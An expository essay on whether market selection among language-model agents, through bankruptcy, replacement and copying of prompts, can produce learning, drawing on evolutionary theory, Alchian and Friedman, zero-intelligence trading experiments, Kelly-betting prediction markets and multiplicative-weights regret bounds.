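# Can Economic Selection Among AI Agents Produce Learning?

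## What selection and learning mean here

Under economic selection, AI agents must earn money to keep running. An agent that spends more than it earns eventually stops, while a profitable one stays and, in many designs, also leaves copies. The idea borrows from natural selection and business competition. Some writers expect it to make agents steadily more capable, while others think it only sorts the agents that someone has already built. Much of that disagreement comes from the meanings of "selection" and "learning", which people tend not to distinguish in everyday speech.

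### The agents, and how they end

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. By itself, the model is stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one request to the next. The program around it supplies whatever makes the agent look like a continuing worker. For example, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) surrounds a stateless model with separate processes for memory, perception and evaluation, and with a "metabolism" that runs on a budget.

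The system prompt is the standing text instruction that the program places before every request. Two agents on the same model can behave very differently if one is told to work carefully and the other to reply in one word. A frozen model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change during an experiment, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from elsewhere, such as the prompt or the memory (files that the program writes and later feeds back to the model). The budget is a balance of money or credit that rises with income and falls with running costs.

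Persistent agents keep their identity, memory and budget over a long run of interactions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems whose future behaviour depends on durable state from earlier interactions, including memories and task ledgers. Companies have begun to sell the idea too. PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026) advertises agents that keep their memories, earnings and losses after a job ends.

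*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which twenty agents did arithmetic for 25 rounds. All of them used one frozen model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each round, every agent got the same problem: multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for submitting any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer also brought a fine of 500, for a net loss of 400. An agent in that version had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and three wrong answers at the start would bankrupt it. The agents had no memory, got no feedback, and weren't told how the market paid.

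An agent "dies" in this market when its balance falls below zero. The experimenters then replace it with a new agent, whose prompt is a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the company Emergence AI's simulated worlds, which Euronews (2026) described, an agent could die by running out of energy or by losing a vote at a council meeting. An operator can also suspend an agent that cannot pay and keep its files in case someone tops up the account. The method matters for learning because suspension preserves whatever the agent had stored, deletion destroys it, and replacement passes on only what the designer chose to copy.

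### Selection

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population because some members survive longer or leave more copies than others. In market selection, survival or copying depends on money earned and spent. Both can occur without any individual agent changing.

The standard account of how selection drives evolution comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which carry over to agents fairly directly:

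1. Individuals differ from one another (variation). In the arithmetic market they differ in their prompts, and so in how they work.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Some prompts lead to bankruptcy sooner, and some get copied more.
3. Fitness is heritable (heredity). The copy of a profitable agent tends to be profitable too.

The third principle is the one a careless design can break. Suppose the rewriting step scrambled each prompt so badly that a good parent's copies did no better than anyone else's. Agents would still go bankrupt, and the market would still favour some over others in every round, but improvements would not build up from one generation to the next.

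Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's summary perhaps the most commonly cited one, though he also offers two formulations of his own. Lewontin later described variation, heredity and differential fitness as both necessary and sufficient, in a passage quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. The 1970 version is attractive for agents because it assumes so little. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and explicitly allowed cultural inheritance, so a paragraph of English can be the inherited material. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The agents of Pilgrim and colleagues are similar because one agent's correct answer takes no income from another, and they affect each other only through which agent gets copied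 into an empty place.

Elimination alone satisfies much less of this scheme. Take three agents that answer correctly 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and remove the worst, then the next worst. Average accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and stops there, because removal cannot produce an agent better than the best one present at the start. This is selection by the definition above, but there are no offspring, so there is no heredity in Lewontin's sense. Copying with variation (the changes made when an agent is copied, whether at random or by a language model) can raise accuracy past that limit. A copy of the 80% agent may reach 85%. That copy is then the most likely to be copied, and the next round of changes starts from 85%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* similarly describes Lewontin's conditions in biology as one turn of a cycle that may explain adaptation once it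 repeats.

Somebody also has to decide what the cycle favours. In ordinary machine learning, researchers specify what success looks like, as the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* explains. Reinforcement learning, for example, adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward. In a market, the payment rule defines success, even if no agent ever sees it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) uses Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. The arithmetic market is a breeder setting because the experimenters chose the prices and the rule for picking parents. They concede that their design is close to an evolutionary algorithm (a search method that copies and alters its best candidates) with money as the score. An agent that rented its own server and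 paid for its own copies would be closer to an ecosystem, where results from breeder settings may not hold.

### Learning, and how to test for it

Learning is a change that is caused by experience, persists somewhere, and improves performance in new situations. Average performance in a market can rise even if one of these conditions is not met, so a claim of learning needs evidence for all three.

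A population of agents can fit its past customers perfectly and still fail with new ones. Experimenters can check whether a gain carries over by using held-out tasks, which they keep back until selection has finished. How much the test shows depends heavily on how far these tasks differ from the old ones. Pilgrim and colleagues change the numbers every round, so no agent can profit from a stored answer, but the form of the problem never varies. Division, word problems or a different payment rule would each be a harder test. *Evolutionary Connectionism* draws a similar distinction in biology, between organisms that are merely fit across the set of past environments and those organised so that they can adapt to new environments.

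Experience in the market may not have caused the gain, because profitable agents may spread through luck. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that unequal rates of reproduction alone do not show that a trait was responsible, so they do not distinguish selection from drift, the biologists' word for change by chance. In the arithmetic market, an agent that is right half the time has only a one-in-eight chance of going bankrupt within three rounds, so surviving a few rounds is little evidence of skill.

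Biased copying is a less obvious explanation for improvement, and language models make it a more serious concern. A model rewriting a prompt has its own tendencies, and might add advice about care and clarity regardless of which agents went bankrupt. Over many generations, those tendencies could improve a population without any market selection. A neutral control tests for this by keeping copying and variation but leaving survival to chance. Pilgrim and colleagues ran one in which they dropped all payments, removed two agents at random each round, chose parents at random from the whole population, and kept the rewriting instruction unchanged. They note that an earlier study of cooperation among language-model agents, by Vallinder and Hughes, lacked such a control and could not rule out this bias.

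A neutral control does not account for ability the model already had. A frozen model that can do long multiplication when told to write out its steps could do so before the market opened. If selection produces the prompt "write out your steps", the result is elicitation, which draws out an existing ability rather than creating a new one. A sensible check is to give the same model a good prompt written by a person and see how much of the gain remains. Elicitation can still count as modest learning, because the surviving prompts contain a useful instruction that the first ones lacked, but the ability to multiply came from the model's training.

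The remaining test asks where the change is stored, and it has three possible answers.

### Agent, lineage and population

Suppose two agents each start with 1,000 units in the arithmetic market. Agent A answers at once and is right 50% of the time, while Agent B writes out its steps and is right 90% of the time. These success rates are invented, but the prices come from Pilgrim and colleagues. On average, A loses 150 units a round and B gains 50, so after six rounds A has about 100 units left and B has about 1,300.

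Neither agent has changed, but if customers send work to agents in proportion to each agent's wealth, the share of correct answers they receive has risen from 70% to about 87%. The improvement is in how wealth is distributed between the agents, so resetting their balances would erase it without changing either agent.

Now suppose A goes bankrupt and the experimenter replaces it with a copy of B, adding a line to the copy's prompt about checking the result by a second method. If the copy is right 95% of the time, it earns 75 units a round and will probably become a parent itself. This improvement occurs in the lineage, meaning an agent and all its direct and indirect copies. Again, no agent got better during its own life, because the copy started with a better prompt than B had.

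Finally, suppose B has a memory and customers tell it which answers were wrong. B records that it keeps losing a digit when it carries, consults the note on later problems, and makes fewer mistakes. Here a single agent has learned, without any agent going bankrupt. If B's owner deletes it, what it learned is lost too, unless its notes pass to a copy, in which case B's lineage retains what B learned.

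These levels are easy to confuse, and a gain at one can be a loss at another. In Lewontin's example from the mould *Aspergillus*, a mutant particle in the cytoplasm outcompetes the normal kind within the cell, but an organism that carries only the mutant dies. A line of agents could likewise prosper through habits that make the market's overall answers worse.

### What the two sides claim

On the sceptical view, survival pressure only filters agents. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates filtering with a toy that sorts balls by size, so that only the smallest reach the bottom. The toy does not make any ball smaller. Bankruptcy seems to work in much the same way. An agent that fails is gone, so it cannot learn from its failure. The survivors are still doing what their prompts already had them do, which happened to be profitable, perhaps for reasons peculiar to that market.

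Philosophers of biology have debated a closely related claim. Sober, and later Denis Walsh and Joel Pust, held that natural selection cannot explain why a particular organism has the traits it does. Birch (2012) notes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that this position still allows selection to explain why a type of trait arises in a population, but argues that even the restricted conclusion rests on a faulty criterion of what counts as explanatory. The dispute matters less for agents, because we can measure whether the prompts in a lineage have improved without first deciding what explains one agent's prompt.

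Optimists argue that an agent that earns more than it spends can keep running, use the surplus to pay for copies, and pass on what it has learned to them. For example, an agent that translates documents might notice that clients send back work with unconverted units, and add a rule about units to the instructions of every copy it makes. Copies with better rules earn more and make more copies, so the stock of useful rules grows even though nobody retrains the model. Biological evolution mostly depends on chance mutations that happen to help. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in a statement on the work of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, expects evolving AI to inherit acquired traits and to improve its function by design.

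A stronger version of the claim is that the pressure to survive itself produces adaptive intelligence. *AI Systems Have No Hunger*, a forum post presented as an outsider's thought experiment, attributes such intelligence to the need to take in more energy than one spends, and proposes permanently deleting AI agents when their balance reaches zero. This intuition is shaky because many organisms under severe energy constraints have remained very simple, and an agent cannot tell from an empty account which of its decisions emptied it.

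The version with accumulating rules is harder to dismiss, and the comparison to a sorting toy does not answer it, because the balls in a toy are not copied or varied. When copying and variation follow each round of filtering, the next round filters a different population, and a lineage can end up with prompts that no founder had. The sceptics have a strong case that elimination by itself is not learning, and that a memoryless agent does not learn during its own lifetime. They need a further argument to extend the claim to lineages.

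In the optimists' account, an agent found the useful rule about units by noticing a pattern in its rejected work, and the market then spread it. The language model might account entirely for that discovery, with the money contributing little beyond a crude way of choosing which notes to keep. A rule can also spread because the agent that wrote it was lucky, or because it brings in money while making the work worse. The two sides therefore make different predictions about a lineage that has been through many rounds of bankruptcy and copying. If the optimists are right, it should outperform both its founders and a neutral lineage of the same age on new tasks, and by more than a well-written prompt could achieve on the same model. The sceptics expect most of that advantage to vanish once the payment rule or the tasks change.

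## What elimination does to a fixed set of agents

Long before AI agents existed, economists argued that a market can improve as loss-making firms leave it, even if the remaining firms never change. Later work on trading added that a market's rules can produce much of the performance people usually credit to clever traders. Together, these arguments explain how a market could look intelligent even if none of its participants learn.

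### Alchian's travellers

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit, because profit maximisation is no guide to action when the future is uncertain. Each choice has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap, so a manager cannot know in advance which choice will earn the most. Alchian proposed looking instead at which firms remain. Firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

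In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. A late arrival might credit their drivers with foresight, though they had none. If the petrol then moves to another road, the cars stranded there start up again, and the pattern of travel changes although no driver has changed route. Alchian says that the environment "adopted" the survivors.

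The second half of the story depends on the stranded drivers still being there. If the operator of an agent market deletes every bankrupt agent, it may have no suitable agent left when customers want something different.

Alchian's example about wages is closer to an ordinary market. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it has not adjusted its workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have a cost advantage, so they survive more often, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Similarly, if a model provider doubled its price per token, agents whose prompts make them write at length would go bankrupt more often. The remaining agents would write less on average, even if no prompt had changed.

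Survival on these terms requires fairly little. An agent needs positive profits, which it can earn by being better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race, in Alchian's example, even if all the runners loaf.

A trading tournament at the Santa Fe Institute shows how much depends on those competitors. Cliff (2008) recounts in *Market-Based Systems* that entrants submitted more than 30 trading programs, and one of the simplest won. Todd Kaplan's "sniper" waited until the buyers' and sellers' prices had nearly met, or time was running out, and then took the deal. It beat programs that used statistical forecasts and learning algorithms, but it relied on other traders to do the haggling and performed poorly among copies of itself. If a market eliminated all the other programs, the remaining snipers would each wait for the others to haggle.

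### How luck imitates skill

Alchian warned against taking long survival as good evidence of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's account, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years and, if the players leave the game to their heirs, about a dozen are still playing after a thousand years.

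The chance that a lead lasts n tosses is roughly √(2/(πn)), which gives closer to 80 pairs and 8. This chance shrinks slowly because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so cutting the number of survivors to a tenth takes a hundred times as long. A firm that has lasted a century may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can judge whether it was without knowing how many firms started.

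Shorter contests have the same problem. If 1,024 agents with no skill each play ten rounds decided by fair coin tosses, each agent's chance of winning all ten is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so on average one agent will do it. If the agents instead meet in pairs and the losers drop out, one agent is certain to finish with ten straight wins. The winner's record is therefore no evidence of skill, although the same record would be impressive for an agent picked beforehand.

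Skill can take a long time to show. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit per round on average, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 10 across rounds. After n rounds, its average gain has a standard error of 10/√n, which measures how far chance typically moves that average. People often take a result seriously once it is two standard errors from zero. An average gain of 1 reaches that threshold when the standard error falls to 0.5, which takes 400 rounds.

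Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market was less noisy than this. In the version with fines, though, an agent that was right 90% of the time would still need 36 rounds to meet the same standard, and the market ran for 25.

Agents can go bankrupt before there is enough evidence to tell whether they have an edge. Suppose every agent in the 400-round example starts with a balance of 100 that follows a random walk. About one in eight agents with the edge of 1 will go bankrupt within the 400 rounds, while about 40% of agents with no edge will survive. If 10 agents out of 1,000 have the edge, roughly 9 of them will survive alongside nearly 400 that have none. Elimination raises the skilled share from 1% to a little over 2%, but a customer who picked a survivor at random would almost certainly get one that had no edge and survived by luck.

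Picking the richest survivor is a better method, but that agent may only be lucky. Among 1,024 agents with no edge, the luckiest will typically be about 650 units ahead after 400 rounds. That is an apparent edge of 1.6 per round, more than the skilled agents really have. Resetting the survivors' balances and running fresh rounds would test for this, because agents with an edge will keep it on average and the lucky ones will average no gain.

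### Friedman's stronger claim

*One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that evolutionary economists now admire Alchian's paper as the revival of their tradition, while many mainstream economists admire it as a defence of profit maximisation.

Milton Friedman made the best-known argument of the second kind in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that fell far short of this would be unlikely to stay in business for long. He compared firms to an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, even if he knows none.

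Friedman claims more than Alchian did. Alchian held that an economist could predict which kinds of firm will do relatively well when conditions change. Friedman's argument requires the survivors to be close to the best possible, and elimination cannot achieve this unless some firm was already close to the best. Alchian recognised that how common a behaviour becomes depends on its chance of appearing in the first place as well as its chance of surviving. He saw no assurance that the behaviours more likely to survive are also more likely to appear.

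Edith Penrose had already attacked the biological analogy in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952). Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support. Firms have no comparable birth rate, and new ones enter a trade because someone expects to make a profit. A theory that leaves out the desire for profit therefore can't explain the competition that is supposed to select among firms. Penrose also pointed out that firms can deliberately change their environment, whereas Alchian's travellers could only find petrol or run out. The designer of an agent market can create competition by deciding how many agents enter, but the designer's choices then partly explain whatever the market produces.

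Sidney Winter's objection in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) bears more directly on learning. A firm's habits and decision rules last from year to year, but its profits depend on what it does in the conditions that arise. Two very different rules can lead to the same action for a long time. One shop may set its prices 20% above cost out of custom, while another arrives at 20% by studying its customers. They earn the same until demand changes, when the customary markup may ruin the first shop.

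Agents have the same ambiguity. An agent prompted to always quote prices in dollars and one prompted to use the client's currency are equally profitable while every client is American. Selection can't favor one over the other, however many other agents go bankrupt.

Winter added that the profitable firms must also expand for their habits to displace the others, and nothing guarantees that they will. Friedman's conclusion may hold, but only in a stable industry with many varied competitors and little noise.

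### Traders with no intelligence

Shyam Sunder came across a different explanation for successful markets while teaching a course on program trading after the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that his students wrote trading programs and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy that chose prices at random. To their surprise, a market of twelve copies did about as well as a market of people. They spent months looking for bugs and found many, but fixing them did not change the result.

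Gode and Sunder published the experiment in 1993. It used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices at any time, and a deal happens when a bid and an asking price meet. Each buyer had a private value for the item and each seller a private cost. If a buyer with a value of 90 buys from a seller with a cost of 60, the deal creates a gain of 30, and the price only determines how they split it. Allocative efficiency is the total gain from all deals as a percentage of the largest total possible.

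*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes how Gode and Sunder compared human traders with "zero-intelligence" programs in markets of twelve traders, under five different patterns of supply and demand. The humans were graduate business students. The programs drew prices at random between 1 and 200. Unconstrained programs could offer any price in that range, even one that would lose them money. Constrained programs drew only prices that would not cause a loss, so a buyer with a value of 90 never bid more than 90. Both the humans and the constrained programs were close to 99% efficient, while the unconstrained programs reached no more than about 90%.

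A simplified auction shows how random bids can produce a sensible result. One seller has an item that cost nothing to make. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at some lower figure v. Each bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large enough crowd, somebody bids almost v. The best buyer therefore wins only by bidding above v, which happens with probability 1 − v. The rest of the time, a buyer who values the item at v gets it. Expected efficiency is

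(1 − v) × 1 + v × v = 1 − v + v².

This expression has a minimum of 75%, at v = ½, which matches Sunder's bound. Rivals who value the item much less rarely win it, and little efficiency is lost when it goes to one who values it nearly as much. This result comes from the rule that the highest bid wins, without any bidder weighing these things up. Handing the item to a random member of the crowd could bring efficiency close to zero. According to Sunder, letting sellers name prices as well raises the worst case to 81%.

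Sunder stresses that the experiment with one-line traders involved no learning or natural selection. No program went bankrupt or was replaced by a better one, so the experiment is not evidence about elimination. It does undermine the common inference that an efficient market must have intelligent traders.

### Where random trading falls short

Researchers disagree about how unintelligent these traders were. Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as a budget constraint, which a market could enforce. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reply that the rule limits buyers to what the item is worth to them, whereas a budget would limit them to the money they have. Market organisers do not know what the item is worth to each buyer, and have no reason to turn away a buyer who has more money than that. On their account, the rule is a small piece of rational behaviour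 by the trader, so the fall in efficiency without it shows that behaviour matters.

This seems right, and it is relevant to AI agents because it can be hard to work out what a job will cost before quoting a price. The detailed rules of the auction also matter. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which Gode and Sunder's results depended crucially on a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol.

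Random traders are also bad at finding the right price. In theory, prices should settle where buyers want to buy as much as sellers offer. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that their average price can be far from this equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability predicts the error.

Suppose ten sellers each have one item that costs them 50, and five buyers each want one and value it at 100. Because there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to 50. If sellers instead ask random prices of 50 or more and buyers bid random prices of 100 or less, deals occur at prices from 50 to 100, and the average is well above 50. Once all five buyers have bought, the market is still perfectly efficient because each deal creates a gain of 50 whatever the price, but the buyers have paid more than the competitive price.

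Cliff and Bruten responded with a "zero-intelligence-plus" trader, which learns one number, the margin between its price and its cost or value. It adjusts this margin after seeing what other traders do. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 40% asks for 70, and another seller accepts a bid of 60. The first seller then moves part of the way towards 60. If it moves by 30% of the gap, it asks for 67, a margin of 34%. (The full rule adds some randomness and smooths successive changes.) Markets of these traders came significantly closer to the human results. The learning is very modest, but it takes place within a single agent.

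Efficiency is a poor measure of this kind of learning because random traders already bring it close to its maximum. Price variation does show a difference. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for constrained random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for a model that learned from recently accepted and rejected offers. There was also a hint of learning in Gode and Sunder's data. Ladley reports that the distribution of profits among the human traders tended weakly to move towards the theoretical prediction from one day to the next, while the distribution among the random programs did not.

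An individual trader can also earn more by learning, even in a market that works well without it. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning to find strategies that earned more against zero-intelligence traders. In a 2001 IBM experiment that Cliff describes, adaptive programs traded directly against people and beat them. The zero-intelligence-plus programs averaged an efficiency of 1.03, while the people averaged 0.88.

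An operator who wants to know whether agents have learned should look at how individual agents perform, and whether they adjust when conditions change, before looking at the total gains from trade. The success of random traders in Gode and Sunder's experiment does not show that selection can never produce learning, because the experiment contained no selection. Alchian removed all adaptation from his first model only to isolate the effect of the environment, and then restored it. In his full account, firms copy successful rivals, and some innovate by copying them imperfectly.

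## How a market of fixed agents can learn as a whole

Bankruptcy separates agents only into survivors and failures, so an agent that barely broke even counts the same as one that tripled its money. A market can use the difference between them if richer agents have more influence over what it produces, for example because customers send them more work. Under some rules, the resulting shifts in wealth exactly match how a statistician would revise beliefs as evidence comes in, even though the agents themselves don't change.

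### Three bettors and a coin

Suppose three agents bet against one another on repeated tosses of a coin. The first believes that heads has probability 0.3, the second 0.5 and the third 0.7, and these beliefs never change. Each agent starts with 100 units.

The agents choose their stakes by a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run if the bettor's belief is right. Let m be the price of a ticket that pays 1 unit if the coin lands heads. An agent with a belief p above m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth on heads. If p is below m, it stakes a fraction (m − p)/m on tails. Agents therefore stake more when they disagree more with the price, but they stake everything only if they are certain.

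*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that if agents ignore their own effect on the price, the price that balances the two sides is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. The opening price is therefore 0.5. The third agent stakes 40 units on heads, the first stakes 40 on tails, and the second does not bet because the price matches its belief. If the coin lands heads, the first agent has 60 units left and the third has 140. The price rises to 0.553, which is above the second agent's belief, so the second agent starts betting on tails.

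Three heads followed by one tail give these balances:

| After | Agent believing 0.3 | Agent believing 0.5 | Agent believing 0.7 | Price of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 60 | 100 | 140 | 0.553 |
| Heads | 33 | 90 | 177 | 0.596 |
| Heads | 16 | 76 | 208 | 0.628 |
| Tails | 31 | 102 | 167 | 0.591 |

The final shares of the money are about 0.10, 0.34 and 0.56.

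Suppose a statistician with no money at stake initially thinks the three values are equally likely. The chance of three heads and then a tail is 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.0189 under the first value, 0.0625 under the second and 0.1029 under the third. Dividing each by their sum, 0.1843, gives the statistician's new probabilities of 0.10, 0.34 and 0.56, which equal the agents' shares.

The match is exact because Kelly betting multiplies an agent's wealth by p/m when the coin lands heads and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it lands tails, whichever side the agent bet on. Each factor is the probability the agent gave to the outcome, divided by the market's average probability for it.

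### Selection and Bayes' rule

The statistician was using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis Hᵢ after some evidence E:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E)

Biologists have an equation of the same form for natural selection in a large population. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, fᵢ is the fitness of that type (the average number of offspring), and f̄ is the mean fitness of the whole population, then the share in the next generation is

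xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄

This is the discrete replicator equation. Types with above-average fitness take up a larger share, and the others shrink. Two researchers noticed the resemblance independently in 2009. Shalizi (2009) was studying how Bayesian updating behaves when every hypothesis is wrong, and reports in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that the analogy with evolution led to the results. Harper (2009) set out the correspondence term by term in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*. The Kelly market fits alongside it:

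| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation | Kelly market |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Share of a type in the population | Agent's share of the money |
| Probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Fitness of the type | Probability the agent gave to the actual outcome |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean fitness | Market price of the actual outcome |
| Posterior probability | Share in the next generation | Agent's new share of the money |

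The replicator equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size, including agents that grow because they advertise heavily. Their rising share would not be evidence of the quality of their work. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out more generally that many systems share the form of the equation without being instances of Bayesian inference, and repeats Shalizi's own caution that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, rather than the reverse.

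One reason is that fitness can depend on who else is in the population. Harper treats Bayes' rule as a special case because the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis does not depend on how popular the other hypotheses are. But Kaplan's sniper, the trading program that won by letting others haggle, earns less as snipers become common, so its share of a market cannot serve as the probability that sniping is the best strategy.

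The match also concerns only the population, not how its members work. In some models in evolutionary game theory, the players themselves reason by Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) distinguishes these from models in which the replicator equation itself performs the update. The coin market is of the second kind, because its agents never change.

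### How close the market comes to its best agent

The statistician's calculation is correct if one of the three hypotheses is true. Usually none is exactly true, so a more useful guarantee compares the market with its best agent and holds for any sequence of coin flips.

Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by log loss, which is ln(1/q) when the market gave probability q to the outcome that occurred. A confident prediction that comes true costs little, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Let L be the market's total loss and Lᵢ the total loss of agent i, which began with a share wᵢ of the money. Multiplying together all the agent's gains and losses gives its final share, wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). No agent can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1, and therefore

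L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The market's regret is its total loss minus that of its best agent. It can never exceed a fixed limit, however many tosses the agents bet on. With three equally wealthy agents the limit is ln 3, or about 1.1, and with a thousand it is 6.9. In the four tosses above, the market lost 2.79 and its best agent lost 2.27, so the regret was about 0.52. The limit holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the regret as large as possible.

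Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with random fixed beliefs about an event whose true probability was 0.5. Over 150 periods, the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred so far. The plain average of 100 random beliefs is about 0.5 to begin with, so a final price near 0.5 is weak evidence of learning. Better evidence comes from the market after 15 periods, when the event had happened 10 times and most of the money had moved to agents with beliefs near two-thirds, in almost exactly the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes.

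Unweighted averages are often hard to beat. In an online contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues mention, the average of all predictions outperformed 99.7% of the participants. Anyone who credits a market with learning should therefore check that its wealth-weighted answer beats the answer its agents would give with equal balances.

### Markets that pay for work

Most agents sell work instead of betting. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, an agent received 100 units for an answer whether it already had 200 units or 2,000. Because an agent's gains did not grow with its wealth, the agents' shares of the money did not follow the replicator equation.

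They would come closer if customers gave each agent work in proportion to its wealth. Suppose each agent then gains 10% of its balance in a round when it answers correctly and loses 10% when it does not. If one agent is right half the time, another is right 90% of the time, and they start with equal balances, then with typical luck the better agent will hold about 88% of their combined money after 25 rounds.

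This is an example of the multiplicative weights algorithm, in which each option has a weight and the weights change in every round by a factor of

1 + ε × payoff

before rescaling so that they add up to 1. The number ε is the step size, here 0.1, and payoffs run from −1 to 1. As Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) explain in their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, researchers in varied fields have used this idea, usually with very similar proofs. If the step size becomes extremely large and payoffs are positive, the 1 stops mattering and the rule turns into the replicator equation, as *Making the most of potential* shows.

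Multiplicative weights also has a regret bound, which Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012) use in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*. With n agents and T rounds, and a fairly small step size, the market's total payoff falls short of its best agent's total by at most

εT + (ln n)/ε

The first term is the loss from reacting too strongly to each result, and the second is the loss from moving money too slowly. The bound is smallest when ε = √(ln n / T), which limits the total shortfall to 2√(T ln n). For 20 agents over 10,000 rounds, that is about 346, or 0.035 per round. Over 25 rounds, the length of the arithmetic market, the bound is about 0.7 per round, which is weak when payoffs only range from −1 to 1.

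The best-known link between this algorithm and evolution involves sexual reproduction. Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) show in *Algorithms, games, and evolution* that, when fitness differences are small, the standard equations for a sexual population become those of a repeated game between genes in which each gene uses multiplicative weights. A gene's moves are its alleles, or variants, and the probability of each move is that allele's frequency in the population. All the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism they build, and the strength of selection is the step size.

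Sex keeps breaking up combinations of genes, so an allele spreads according to how well it does on average with the other genes it is combined with. Suppose one allele has a fitness of 1.10 with one partner allele and 0.90 with another. While the two partners are equally common, its average fitness is 1.00, so a rival with a fitness of 1.03 with either partner will spread faster. Without sex, selection would favour the 1.10 combination as a whole. Agent markets that copy a whole prompt from one parent are asexual in this sense. A market that assembled prompts from interchangeable paragraphs would reward paragraphs that work well in many prompts.

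*On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm* (Meir and Parkes, 2015) extends the match between sexual evolution and multiplicative weights to any strength of selection. It also shows that asexual reproduction already amounts to multiplicative weights with a single player. This is a reason not to say that the role of sex is to enable the algorithm, as Papadimitriou, a co-author of the original paper, joked he was tempted to in the press release *When genes play games* (2014). Chastain and colleagues had said that the process maximises a trade-off between cumulative performance and diversity. Meir and Parkes reply that this property holds wherever the population settles, so it is not evidence of a special advantage. The equivalence is real, but it does not show that evolution finds especially good solutions.

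### When accurate agents lose their money

So far the agents with the best beliefs have ended up with the money. This depends on how agents bet, how much they spend and what they can bet on.

An accurate agent can still go broke if it bets recklessly. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and an agent that knows this stakes its whole balance on heads at every toss. This maximises its expected profit, but it loses everything on the first tail and has a 12% chance of surviving 20 tosses. A Kelly bettor with a worse estimate may then collect the wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the market can do worse than their guarantee for Kelly bettors suggests.

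The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which traders survive in more general markets. In 1992 they showed that a trader who divides wealth among assets according to the true probability that each will pay out eventually owns everything, provided the other traders use different, simple rules. They later considered traders who choose how much to save. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), they found that survival in a complete market, where traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event, depends only on the accuracy of a trader's beliefs and the trader's patience.

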